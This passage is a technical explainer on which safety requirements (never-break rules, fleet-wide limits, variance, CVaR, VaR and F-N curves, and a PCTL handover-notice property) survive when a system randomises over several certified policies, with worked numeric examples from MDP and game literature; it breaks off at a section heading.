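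The opposite replacement can be even more demanding. A mixed strategy that imitates a policy flipping a coin at every step forever has to draw from uncountably many pure policies, infinitely many of which need unlimited memory. Kuhn's theorem does not account for the finite memory of real computers. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (2022) classifies finite-memory policies by whether they randomize their initial memory, their actions or their memory updates, and shows that these choices affect which behaviour a policy can produce. A lottery over finitely many pure policies with finite memory needs to randomize only the initial memory.

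## Rules that must never be broken

Some rules must never be broken. For example, a hospital may require that its robot never enter an operating theatre. "Never" can have three meanings in such a rule.

A rule holds *surely* if no possible run breaks it. A run is possible if the policy may take every action in it and the world model allows every transition. A rule holds *almost surely* if the runs that break it have total probability zero, even if some of them are possible. The commuter who never gives up on the train gets to work almost surely but not surely. Each attempt can fail, so a run in which every attempt fails is possible, but its probability is zero.

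When a rule forbids an event, there is usually no difference between breaking the rule with probability zero and never breaking it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains why. A run that enters a forbidden state does so after finitely many steps, and a finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. This assumes that the model gives a positive probability to everything that can happen. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) because a model of normal behaviour may assign probability zero to something that a hostile environment could still do.

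The third meaning involves such an environment, or any other adversary whose behaviour has no known probabilities. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, require a policy to satisfy the rule on every run, or with probability one, whatever the adversary does. They also note that a sure property in an MDP is already such a guarantee. Its definition ignores probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary decides every chance event.

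### Why a small weight is not enough

A lottery can produce any run that at least one of its components with positive weight can produce, and no others. So a lottery surely obeys a rule exactly when each of those components surely obeys it.

The same is true of almost-sure properties. The lottery's probability of breaking the rule is the weighted average of its components' probabilities. Probabilities can't be negative, so the average is zero exactly when every component with positive weight has probability zero of breaking the rule.

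Both properties therefore survive mixing. The converse also holds, so if a lottery never breaks a rule, no component with positive weight breaks it either. Under an average limit, a component well below the limit can offset one above it. That can't happen here, because no component's probability of breaking the rule can be below zero. If a component with weight w breaks the rule with probability b, the lottery breaks it with probability at least wb. Cutting the weight from 1% to 0.01% makes these breaches a hundred times rarer, but only a weight of zero removes them. The compliance team was therefore right to reject every lottery that included an offending system.

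Chatterjee and Henzinger state that a sure guarantee never requires a randomized policy, because a policy that is safe whatever its random choices turn out to be stays safe if a developer fixes those choices in advance.

If the developer replaces the initial draw with random choices at each step, the distribution over runs stays the same, so every almost-sure property is kept. Every sure property is also kept if the lottery has finitely many components. Each finite beginning of a run must be possible under some component, so at least one of the finitely many components must allow all the beginnings of that run. With infinitely many components, a sure property can be lost. In the closed room with the coin button, each pure policy leaves after a fixed number of presses, so it leaves on every run. But a policy that imitates the lottery by tossing a coin at each possible exit has one run in which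 it presses the button forever.

### How often to draw

Suppose one component of a lottery has a weight of 1% and breaks a rule in 10% of its episodes, while all the other components obey the rule. In any one episode, the lottery breaks the rule with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%. An operator who runs 1,000 episodes can draw a new component for each one, or draw a single component and use it for all of them, which in effect turns the 1,000 episodes into one long episode.

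With a new draw for each of the 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a single draw for all the runs, there is a 99% chance of getting a component that obeys the rule, in which case no breach occurs. In the other 1% of cases, the faulty component handles every run and breaks the rule about 100 times.

| New draw | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches if there are any | Expected number of breaches |
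|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 63% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Every 100 episodes | 9.6% | 10.5 | 1 |
| Once for all 1,000 episodes | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The better schedule depends on the harm. If a single breach would close the hospital, the operator should draw once. If the hospital can absorb a few breaches but not dozens, the operator should draw every time, which makes the chance of more than ten breaches about one in a hundred million.

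The expected numbers of breaches are equal only if nobody reacts to a breach. If the operator records which component ran and withdraws it after its first breach, there can be at most one breach. The expected number then equals the chance of a breach, which is 0.63 with a new draw every time and 0.01 with a single draw. Infrequent draws are therefore better with monitoring, provided that somebody notices the first breach and it is not catastrophic.

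### Limits on a whole fleet

The 1,000 episodes could also be 1,000 robots that make one trip each. The schedules in the table all meet the same limits on the expected number of breaches, but not the same limits on the number that actually occur. For example, drawing every time satisfies "at most ten breaches, with probability at least 99.5%", while drawing once does not.

Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents under Aggregate Reach-Avoid*, show how much weaker a limit on the mean can be. In one of their simulations, agents cross a grid with a wall that has three openings. For each opening, the probability that more than 30% of the agents crowd into it at once must not exceed 40%. A standard method that limits only the average share put that average at exactly 30%, because the solution with the highest reward was at the limit. The actual share exceeded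 30% in 38% of trials with 10 agents and in 47% with 100. In a large fleet, the actual share is above its average about as often as below it. Adding agents reduces the variation around the average but does not change the average itself, so the rate of violations approaches 50%.

The remedy is to keep the average below the limit by a margin. Fu and Dubey calculate the margin from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by at least d:

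P(X ≥ mean + d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + d²).

If the average is at least σ√((1 − δ)/δ) below the limit, where σ is the standard deviation, the probability of a violation is at most δ.

Their other simulation concerns electric cars. At most half of the fleet may fast-charge at the same time, and the probability of exceeding that limit must be at most 30%. The margin is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations. When only the mean was limited, the fleet exceeded the limit in 45% to 52% of trials at the worst moment. With the margin, the average share fast-charging in a fleet of 100 stayed around 42%, and fleets of 50 or more cars exceeded the limit in at most 8% of trials. The margin reduced the reward by 4% to 8%.

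In these simulations the cars make their random choices independently, so the scatter shrinks as the fleet grows. If a single draw chooses the policy for the whole fleet, the fleet can exceed its limit much more often. Suppose that 20% of cars fast-charge at any time under one policy and 60% under another, and that each policy has half the weight. The average share is 40%, which is below the limit. If each of 100 cars draws its own policy, more than half of them fast-charge at once less than 2% of the time. If one draw decides for all of them, the fleet exceeds the limit about half the time, and adding cars does not help. Fu and Dubey leave shared randomness to future work, so their margins don't cover this case.

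Separate draws can also do harm. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor. They never collide if both keep left or if both keep right. But if each robot independently chooses between these policies with equal probability, they choose conflicting sides half the time and collide. This does not contradict the result about sure properties, because the certificates cover only pairs of robots that follow the same policy. A single draw for both robots preserves the guarantee, but they must share the result. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study teams that face an opponent and cannot share random numbers. They prove that deciding whether such a team can win with more than a given probability is NP-hard, and so probably intractable for large problems.

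### An adversary who cannot see the draw

A lottery can also achieve something against an adversary that none of its components can. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a game in which one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other hides behind one of them. Both choose at the same time. In a single round, the thrower has two pure policies.

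| Thrower's policy | Chance of a hit if the hider is on the left | Chance of a hit if the hider is on the right | Guaranteed chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw left | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Throw right | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Even lottery, with a secret draw | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each pure policy is certain to fail against one of the hider's choices, but choosing between the policies at random with equal odds fails only half the time, wherever the hider stands.

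For the general case, let gᵢ be the probability of success that component i guarantees, which is the lowest it can have against any adversary. An adversary who doesn't know the draw has to behave in a way that works against all the components at once. The worst behaviour against one component may be harmless against another, so the lottery guarantees at least

w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ,

and possibly more. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) gives the same inequality for losses: the worst case of an average loss is at most the average of the worst cases, and it can be much smaller.

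The gain depends on keeping the draw secret, though the odds can be public. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) defines an *oblivious* adversary as one who knows the algorithm and the distribution of its random numbers, but not which numbers will come up. If the hider sees the draw before choosing a window, every throw misses. If the hider learns the right window from a leak 90% of the time, the chance of a hit falls from 50% to 10%.

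Once the adversary sees the draw, the lottery guarantees exactly the weighted average of the gᵢ, which lies between the worst and best of them. A guarantee that every component gives against every adversary therefore survives mixing even if the draw leaks. The hospital's corridor policy lacked this protection because its certificate applied only to crowds that arrived at a particular rate.

Seeing the draw has this effect because the players then move in turn, and the hider reacts to a known choice. *Randomness for Free* (2010) proves that random choices don't make a policy more powerful in games where players take turns and see the full state. They do help when players move simultaneously, and in most games where players see only part of the state.

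In a game of many rounds, the hider can also learn which policy was drawn by watching the throws. If a lottery picks "always throw left" or "always throw right" once, before the game, and the first throw misses, the hider knows which policy is running. The hider then stays behind the other window, and no later throw can hit. A thrower who tosses a new coin in every round has a 50% chance of a hit each time and a 99.9% chance of at least one hit within ten rounds. In an endless game, this thrower eventually hits with probability one.

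De Alfaro and colleagues point out that the thrower could make all these choices at the start, by secretly drawing a complete sequence of lefts and rights. Each sequence is a pure policy that some hider can evade forever, but a randomly drawn sequence succeeds almost surely. This is consistent with the rule that every component must have an almost-sure property if the lottery has it, because the rule covers only components with positive weight, and here the draw is from uncountably many sequences, each with probability zero. If the list of sequences is finite, the hider can pick one and always stand behind the window that it misses, and then escapes at least as often as the lottery draws that sequence. Secrecy can raise a finite lottery's guarantee from 0% to 50% or 99%, but the guarantee can reach 100% only if every component with positive weight already guarantees 100%.

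Sometimes no policy guarantees success with probability one, but some policies come as close as desired. De Alfaro and colleagues call this *limit-sure* success. In their example, a player hides behind a hill and wants to run home while an opponent waits with a single snowball. If the player runs with probability p in each round, the opponent has to guess when to throw, and the player gets home with probability at least 1 − p. A smaller p is safer but slower. At p = 1%, an opponent who holds on to the snowball can keep the player behind the hill for 100 rounds on average. A lottery over policies only averages their success probabilities, so an even lottery over p = 1% and p = 3% gets the player home with probability at least 98%. Anyone who reads "never" as "as rarely as we like" therefore still has to choose an acceptable probability of failure.

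### Strict guarantees and good averages together

The safest policy often performs poorly under ordinary conditions. Bruyère and colleagues therefore introduced *beyond worst-case synthesis*, the search for a policy that meets two requirements. Its value must reach a minimum on every run, whatever the environment does, and its expected value must reach a higher minimum when the environment follows a given probabilistic model. For costs such as travel time, the minimums become maximums. A lottery over policies that each meet both requirements also meets both, because the first is a sure property and the second is an average limit.

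Their example is another commuter, who must always get to work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Choosing randomly between the two would be faster on average than always cycling, but any chance of driving breaks the rule. A better option is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. That takes at most 58 minutes and about 37.5 on average.

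Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) find such a policy in *Expectations or Guarantees?* by first adding the time used so far to the description of each state. They then remove every state from which the environment could force the commuter to be late, and choose the policy that is fastest on average using only the remaining actions. They explain that the policies in this reduced model are exactly those that meet the deadline. Lotteries over these policies therefore need no further check. The drawback is that the model grows with the number of minutes before the deadline.

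This method does not work for long-run averages, because there is no obvious finite description of all the safe policies. Bruyère and colleagues instead alternate between two policies. Suppose a trading system must have a positive average profit per step on every endless run. An ambitious policy gains 1 unit with probability 90% and loses 1 with probability 10% at each step, for an expected profit of 0.8 per step. A cautious policy gains exactly 1 unit every ten steps. The ambitious policy has a positive average profit with probability 1, but not on every run, because it could lose at every step. Any lottery that includes the ambitious policy can therefore also break the requirement.

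The combined policy follows the ambitious one for K steps and adds up the result. If the total is positive, it starts again. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy for L steps, long enough to recover the largest possible loss. With K = 10 and L = 110, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 followed by a gain of 11, so every round ends with a profit. The recovery phase is needed in 0.16% of rounds, and the expected average is about 0.79 per step. With K = 20 and L = 210, recovery is needed about 7 times in a million rounds, and the expected average is within 0.0001 of the ambitious policy's 0.8.

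This works in general because L needs to grow only polynomially with K, while the probability of needing the recovery phase falls exponentially. The strict guarantee therefore barely lowers average performance. If the environment does something that has probability zero in the model, the system switches permanently to a policy that is safe in the worst case.

Some requirements do not allow one policy to compensate for another. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) considers requirements about what must happen repeatedly, such as a server answering requests. A policy may repeatedly cause something that no later action can offset, so the developer has to control when the system switches policies.

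In an example modelled on one of theirs, a computer that makes backups must follow two rules. On every run, it must keep making backups forever, and with probability one, it must use manual backups only finitely many times. An automatic backup succeeds half the time. A policy that uses only automatic backups breaks the first rule because there is a possible run on which they all fail. A policy that uses only manual backups breaks the second. A lottery that could pick either policy breaks both rules.

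A policy that works in rounds can satisfy both. In round i, it makes up to i automatic attempts and makes a manual backup only if they all fail. Every round produces a backup, even if every automatic attempt fails. The expected number of manual backups over an endless run is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so with probability one there are only finitely many. The computer needs to keep an unbounded count of the rounds, and Berthon and colleagues prove that some problems of this kind have no solution with finite memory.

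Both constructions by alternation rely on requirements that are *prefix-independent*, meaning that changing any finite beginning of a run does not affect whether the run complies. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends combined guarantees to averages over windows of limited length. A rule that a robot must never enter the operating theatre is not prefix-independent, because nothing the robot does later can undo a violation. For such a rule, the developer must remove the dangerous actions in advance, as in the commuter's reduced model.

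## Variance and tail risk

Some safety requirements limit how much a system's results may vary from one run to the next. A lottery can break such a limit even when every policy in it meets the limit. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) describes an MDP with eight states and no chance events where this happens. The system makes two choices and gains or loses 1 point each time, so every run ends with a total of −2, 0 or 2. A policy without random choices gets the same total every time, so its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is zero.

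An even lottery over the policy that always gains and the policy that always loses ends half of its runs at 2 and half at −2. The mean is 0 and every run is 2 points away from it, so the variance is 2² = 4. Each policy has zero variance on its own and so meets any variance limit, but the lottery breaks every limit below 4.

Tamar and colleagues use the example to show that the achievable combinations of mean and variance do not form a convex set, unlike the achievable combinations of probabilities. A policy can have a mean of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance, but any mean in between requires random choices. For a mean m between 0 and 2, the smallest possible variance is 2m − m², which is 1 when m = 1.

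### Where the extra variance comes from

Suppose component i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The average square of its result is then σᵢ² + μᵢ². An average square is an ordinary expected value, so the lottery's average square is the weighted sum of these. Subtracting the square of the lottery's mean μ gives the *law of total variance*:

Var = [w₁σ₁² + … + wₙσₙ²] + [w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + … + wₙ(μₙ − μ)²].

The first bracket is the average variance within the components. If each component's variance is at most c, so is this average. The second bracket measures how much the components' means differ, and it is zero only if all components with positive weight have the same mean. A variance limit therefore survives mixing when the components have equal means, but not in general. In the example with eight states, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 4.

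If no two means are more than D apart, the second bracket is at most D²/4. It reaches this value when two components have equal weights and means D apart. Suppose a hospital robot takes 10 minutes on average by the corridor and 14 by the lift, and the time for each route has a variance of 9. The variance of a lottery over the two routes is at most 9 + 4²/4 = 13. A developer who wants to change the weights freely can subtract D²/4 from the variance limit and certify the components against the lower limit.

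Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, also trace the problem to the squared mean in the variance formula. The mean and the average square both depend linearly on the distribution over runs, so squaring the mean is the only source of nonlinearity. A limit on the average squared distance from a fixed target would survive mixing, because that average is linear in the distribution.

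The law of total variance also implies that a lottery's variance is never below the weighted average of its components' variances, so if a lottery meets a variance limit, at least one component meets it too. Similarly, every component of a lottery with zero variance must have zero variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this inequality to prove that if any policy achieves zero variance, some policy without random choices does too.

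### What randomization gains under a variance limit

When the variance limit is above zero, randomization can help. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider a single choice between two actions. The first always yields a reward of 0, and the second yields a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance must not exceed 1/2, the only acceptable deterministic policy takes the first action, for an expected reward of 0.

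A policy that takes the second action with probability p has an expected reward of p. Its variance is p + p(1 − p), where the first term comes from the variance of the second action's reward and the second term from the difference between the two actions' mean rewards. The policy meets the limit if p is at most about 29%. As with the two chatbots, the lottery gains by including a component that breaks the limit on its own.

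A variance limit can also reward wasteful behaviour. In another example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, a system first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability and can then take or refuse a further point. Always taking the further point gives an average of 1.5 points and a variance of 1/4. If the system takes it only after receiving 0, it always ends with 1 point, so the variance is zero. To reduce the variance, a system under a strict enough limit must therefore refuse a further point after receiving the first.

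Finding policies that meet a variance limit can be hard as well. Mannor and Tsitsiklis construct an MDP in which half of the runs stop at once with a total of zero. In the other half, the policy adds or subtracts each number in a list of whole numbers. The variance is zero only if the numbers cancel exactly. Deciding whether some choice of signs makes them cancel is NP-hard, so deciding whether an MDP has a policy with zero variance is also NP-hard.

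For systems that run indefinitely, the result also depends on which kind of variation matters. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a server that streams video. *Global variance* measures how much the long-run average speed differs between runs, and *local variance* measures how much the speed fluctuates around that average within a run. A server that sends 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between gives every viewer an average of 2 megabits per second, but the video stutters.

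| Server policy | Mean speed (Mbit/s) | Global variance | Expected local variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Mbit every third second | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Steady 2 Mbit/s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady 4 Mbit/s | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Even lottery over the two steady policies | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A limit on expected local variance survives mixing because an observer can compute local variance from a single run. A limit on global variance does not survive, because the overall mean depends on the mixing weights. In the last row, every viewer gets a smooth stream, but some get twice the speed of others. Brázdil and colleagues also define a *hybrid variance*, which measures how far the speed at each step is from the overall mean. A limit on hybrid variance does not survive either, for the same reason.

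### The average loss in the worst cases

Variance penalizes unexpectedly good results as much as unexpectedly bad ones. *CVaR* (conditional value-at-risk, or expected shortfall) averages the losses in only the worst cases, taken as a fixed share of all cases. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) describes it as a standard measure that financial regulators use to set capital requirements.

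Suppose a limit applies to the worst 5% of runs. Policy A always loses 1. Policy B loses 5 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing.

| Policy | Worst 5% of runs | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% lose 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% lose 5 and 4% lose nothing | (1% × 5) / 5% = 1 |
| Even lottery over A and B | 0.5% lose 5 and 4.5% lose 1 | (0.5% × 5 + 4.5% × 1) / 5% = 1.4 |

Both policies meet a CVaR limit of 1, but the lottery between them has a CVaR of 1.4. Policy B meets the limit because most of its worst 5% of runs lose nothing. In the lottery's worst 5%, runs of policy A that lose 1 replace those zero-loss runs.

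Tselishchev proves that the CVaR of a lottery is never below the weighted average of its components' CVaRs, so CVaR is concave in mixtures.

The proof starts with the worst 5% of each component's runs. Together these make up 5% of the lottery's runs, and their average loss is the weighted average of the components' CVaRs. But they may not be the worst 5% of the lottery's runs. In the example, they include runs of B that lose nothing and make up 2% of the lottery's runs. Replacing these with more runs of A raises the average loss by (2% × 1)/5% = 0.4. Such a replacement can't lower the average, because the runs added lose at least as much as the runs removed.

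If the worst 5% begins at the same loss for every component, no exchange is necessary and the lottery's CVaR equals the weighted average. A CVaR limit then survives mixing, much as a variance limit does when the means are equal. It also survives at both extremes. For the worst 100% of runs, CVaR is the average loss. For the worst 0%, Tselishchev defines CVaR as the largest loss, ignoring events of probability zero, so a limit on it is an almost-sure property.

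Tselishchev discovered after finishing the paper that Pertaia and Uryasev (2019), in *Fitting heavy-tailed mixture models with CVaR constraints*, had already proved the theorem, and calls their proof more elegant. It relies on a different formula for CVaR, which *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) also uses. For a loss L and a worst share α, the formula is

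CVaR = the minimum over all t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α.

For any fixed t, the expression after "of" is an expected value, so the lottery's value is the weighted average of its components' values. Each component's value can be minimized with a different t, but the lottery needs one t for all of them. Policy A's minimum is 1, at t = 1, and policy B's is also 1, at t = 0. At t = 1, B's value rises to 1 + (1% × 4)/5% = 1.8, and the average is 1.4. At t = 0, A's value rises to 20, and the average is 10.5. The lottery's minimum is therefore 1.4.

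In finance, spreading money over several assets never raises CVaR above the weighted average, so readers who know CVaR from that setting may expect the opposite result. An investor who puts half into A and half into B always loses 0.5 and loses a further 2.5 with probability 1%. The CVaR is 0.5 + (1% × 2.5)/5% = 1, compared with 1.4 for the lottery. The investor holds half of each asset in every run, whereas the lottery puts everything on one of them. Tselishchev proves that the divided investment never has a higher CVaR than the lottery.

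### How far a lottery can exceed a CVaR limit

The damage has an upper bound if losses are never negative. It follows from a lemma in which Tselishchev divides the lottery's worst cases among the components. Let αᵢ be the share of component i's runs that belong to the lottery's worst share α. Then w₁α₁ + … + wₙαₙ = α, and

CVaR of the lottery = (w₁α₁C₁ + … + wₙαₙCₙ)/α,

where Cᵢ is the average loss in the worst share αᵢ of component i's runs. In the example, the lottery's worst 5% contains 9% of A's runs and 1% of B's. The formula gives (0.5 × 9% × 1 + 0.5 × 1% × 5)/5% = 1.4, as before.

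Suppose each component's CVaR for the share α is at most c, where c > 0. There are two cases for the product αᵢCᵢ.

- If αᵢ is at most α, the runs in question are among the component's worst share α. Losses are never negative, so αᵢCᵢ is at most αc.
- If αᵢ is larger than α, the average also covers milder runs. Cᵢ is then at most c, and αᵢCᵢ is at most αᵢc.

In both cases αᵢCᵢ is less than (α + αᵢ)c. The weighted sum of these bounds is 2αc, because the weights sum to one and the weighted sum of the αᵢ is α. Dividing by α shows that the lottery's CVaR is always less than 2c.

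No smaller factor works for every share α. A mixture with 5% weight on policy A and 95% on policy B shows this when B's loss is made rarer and larger while its CVaR stays at 1.

| Probability of B's loss | Size of B's loss | Lottery's CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.76 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.931 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1.948 |

The last column approaches 1.95. For a general share α, with a weight of α on policy A, it approaches 2 − α, which gets arbitrarily close to 2 as α shrinks. A more careful version of the argument above shows that no lottery can exceed 2 − α times the limit.

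The weights in this table are very uneven, and the evenly weighted lottery over the original policies reached only 1.4. But a developer cannot rely on even weights if stakeholders may later renegotiate them. The safe course is to certify every component at half the required limit, because every lottery over those components then meets the full limit.

This bound fails when some runs produce gains, which count as negative losses. Subtracting 1 from every loss in the original example gives both components a CVaR of 0 and the even lottery a CVaR of 0.4, so no multiple of the components' CVaR bounds the lottery's. If gains never exceed b, adding b to every loss lets the same argument apply, and the lottery's CVaR is less than 2c + b.

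### Finding policies that meet a CVaR limit

The theorem affects how a developer searches for a policy. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) uses payoffs instead of losses, so a higher CVaR is better and mixing can lower it. In the paper's main example, a safe action always pays 5, and a risky action pays 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise.

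Both actions have a CVaR of 5 over the worst 20% of runs. The risky action yields 0 in half of those runs and 10 in the other half. Every lottery over the two actions has a lower CVaR than either action alone. An even lottery has a CVaR of 3.75, and the minimum is about 2.8, when the safe action has a weight of 1/9. A system that must keep its CVaR at 5 or above therefore has to commit to one action.

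Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that a lottery's CVaR is never better than the weighted average of the CVaRs of the policies it mixes. (Their lemma writes the lottery as a weighted sum of two payoffs, but the proof mixes the distributions. For a literal sum, the inequality would be reversed, as it is for the divided investment.) A developer whose only requirement is a CVaR limit therefore never needs a randomized policy. For payoffs that depend on the target state reached or on the long-run average, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state is enough.

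That changes when the developer also requires a minimum average payoff. Suppose the average must be at least 6 and the CVaR for the worst 5% at least 2. The safe action averages only 5, and the risky action averages 9 but has a CVaR of 0. A lottery that picks the safe action 75% of the time averages 6. It pays nothing in 2.5% of runs, so its CVaR is 2.5. Any lottery that picks the safe action between 70% and 75% of the time meets both requirements.

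Some problems also require memory. In a variation on the example, the payoff is a long-run average and the choice recurs until the system takes the risky action. A policy without memory that takes the risky action with a fixed positive probability will almost surely take it eventually, so almost every run ends up with the risky payoffs. The system should instead choose at random once, remember the choice and keep to it. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that two memory states are enough for combined limits on the average, the CVaR and a quantile of a single payoff, if the policy can also update its memory at random.

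A policy without random memory updates can need far more memory than one with them. Suppose each attempt to take the risky option succeeds with a probability of one in a million. To take that option in a quarter of its runs, a policy without random updates can stop after about 290,000 attempts, but it has to count them. A policy with random updates can instead stop after each attempt with a probability of three in a million, which has almost the same effect and requires no counting.

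With a single payoff, a developer can find a suitable policy in polynomial time. When only the final state determines the payoff, Křetínský and Meggendorfer try each possible payoff value as the cutoff for the worst cases. Once the cutoff is fixed, the CVaR requirement is linear, so they can use linear programming to find the flow through the MDP, much as Etessami and colleagues do for probabilities.

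With many payoffs, deciding whether any policy can meet all the requirements is NP-hard, even if every requirement is a CVaR limit. The proof uses the fact that a CVaR limit can force a policy to commit to one action. Each forced choice sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false, and a policy can meet all the limits only if some assignment makes the formula true.

### Limits on the probability of a large loss

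A simpler requirement is that the loss exceed a fixed amount in at most 5% of runs. This limit survives mixing because a lottery's probability of exceeding the amount is the weighted average of its policies' probabilities. If the amount is 1, policy A never exceeds it, policy B exceeds it in 1% of runs, and the even lottery exceeds it in 0.5%.

Financial institutions often express this limit as a quantile. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) for the worst 5% is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most 5% of runs. A VaR of at most 1 means exactly that the loss exceeds 1 in at most 5% of runs, so VaR limits survive mixing too. Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that the VaR of a lottery over two policies always lies between the two policies' VaRs.

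However, the lottery's VaR need not be the weighted average of its components' VaRs. In their example with a 75% weight on the safe action, the payoff at the boundary of the worst 5% of runs is 5 for the safe action, 0 for the risky action and 5 for the lottery. The lottery matches the safe action because it pays nothing in only 2.5% of runs. An auditor who measures only the lottery's VaR could therefore overlook a component whose VaR is much worse.

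Nuclear and aviation regulators set limits for accidents of several sizes. An *F-N curve* shows the frequency (F) of accidents with at least N deaths, for each N. The Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses these curves to compare rail accidents with road and air accidents. EDF Energy's *Level 3 PSA* for a proposed British nuclear reactor reports a single point on such a curve, the yearly frequency of events that could kill more than 100 people. ARIA wants to adapt F-N curves for high-stakes AI and find ways to ask the public which curves it would accept.

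A regulator can set a requirement by drawing a limit line that the curve must never cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the line as C/nᵃ, where C sets its height and a its steepness. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a = 1 and a hundred times rarer if a = 2. The higher value reflects a special aversion to large disasters. Each point on the line limits the expected number of accidents of at least that size. If every policy in a mixture meets a given limit, so does the mixture, and the same is true of meeting all the limits at once.

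*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) illustrates the inconsistency with two systems. On average, system 1 has an accident with 10 deaths every 10 years, and system 2 has one with 100 deaths every 100 years. Both just meet a limit of 1/n accidents per year with n or more deaths. When Evans and Høj combine the systems and add their limits, the combination reaches only 55% of its limit, though they argue that two barely tolerable systems should make a barely tolerable combination.

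An even lottery over the two systems gives the same figure.

| | Accidents per year with at least 10 deaths | Accidents per year with at least 100 deaths | Highest share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.01 | |
| System 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Even lottery | 0.055 | 0.005 | 55% |

The property survives mixing despite this inconsistency, because the lottery is safer by this measure than its components. The danger is that a regulator who checks only the lottery could approve it when both systems break the rule. If both had accidents 50% more often, each would reach 150% of the limit, but the even lottery would reach only 82.5% and pass.

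Judging a system by the limit line also leaves out much of its curve. System 1's curve touches the line at one point, and the system causes an average of one death per year. A system whose curve follows the line all the way from 1 to 1,000 deaths causes an average of about 7.5 deaths per year, yet both systems count as equally tolerable.

Evans and Verlander would therefore limit the expected *disutility* of accidents, or their average harm. The measure of harm can rise faster than the number of deaths if society especially fears large disasters. Because the limit applies to an average, it survives mixing, and a lottery between two systems that both break it will break it too. But a single average allows fewer small accidents to offset more frequent catastrophes, which some regulators would want to forbid.

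### What a regulator gives up

A cap on the probability of a large loss does not limit the size of that loss. Suppose that at most 1% of runs may have a loss above 1. Policy B meets this limit, and would still meet it if its rare loss were 5 million instead of 5. A limit on CVaR for the worst 5% of runs distinguishes the two versions, because the larger loss raises the CVaR from 1 to 1 million.

With a CVaR limit, however, the regulator can no longer just approve components once and let stakeholders choose the weights later. Someone has to check each new lottery, or the components have to meet a limit half as high. The stricter limit can exclude useful policies, including both A and B in the example.

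A full limit line avoids part of this trade-off. Suppose that, for every x of at least 1, each component's loss exceeds x with a probability of at most 5%/x. Policies A and B both meet this line, and so does every lottery over them. If losses lie between 0 and M, the line also guarantees that the CVaR for the worst 5% is at most 1 + ln M, or about 5.6 when M = 100.

This guarantee is weaker than the factor-of-two bound for policies A and B, and it holds only if losses have a maximum. A steeper line of 5%/x² keeps the CVaR below 2 however large the losses are. Policy B exceeds that line, because it loses more than 4 in 1% of runs and the line allows only about 0.3%. For harms with no natural maximum, a regulator who expects the weights to change should prefer the steeper line, even though it excludes some policies that would pass a CVaR test on their own.

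## Advance notice of a handover, a temporal-logic property that mixing can break

Limits on variance and tail risk apply to the outcomes of a system's runs. An operator who may have to take over also needs to know, during a run, what is about to happen. Suppose the system must hand over control, and at some point the handover must be at least 90% likely to happen at the next step. The operator then has one step to prepare.

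Engineers can write this requirement in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), where one claim about a probability can sit inside another. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, define two kinds of formula. A *state formula* is true or false at a point in a run, and a *path formula* is true or false of everything that happens from that point on. If φ is a path formula, then P≥q(φ) is a state formula, which is true at a point if φ holds from there with probability at least q. It can in turn form part of a longer path formula. With X for "at the next step" and a for the state in which the handover happens, the requirement is

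P≥1(F P≥0.9(X a)).

The inner claim is that the handover has at least a 90% chance of coming next. The outer claim is that, with probability one, the run reaches a point where the inner claim is true.

An LTL formula with a probability threshold in front survives mixing because the run alone determines whether the formula holds. Whether a run gives advance notice of a handover also depends on the policy, since the same sequence of states can include a warning under one policy and none under another.

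### Two policies that both give notice

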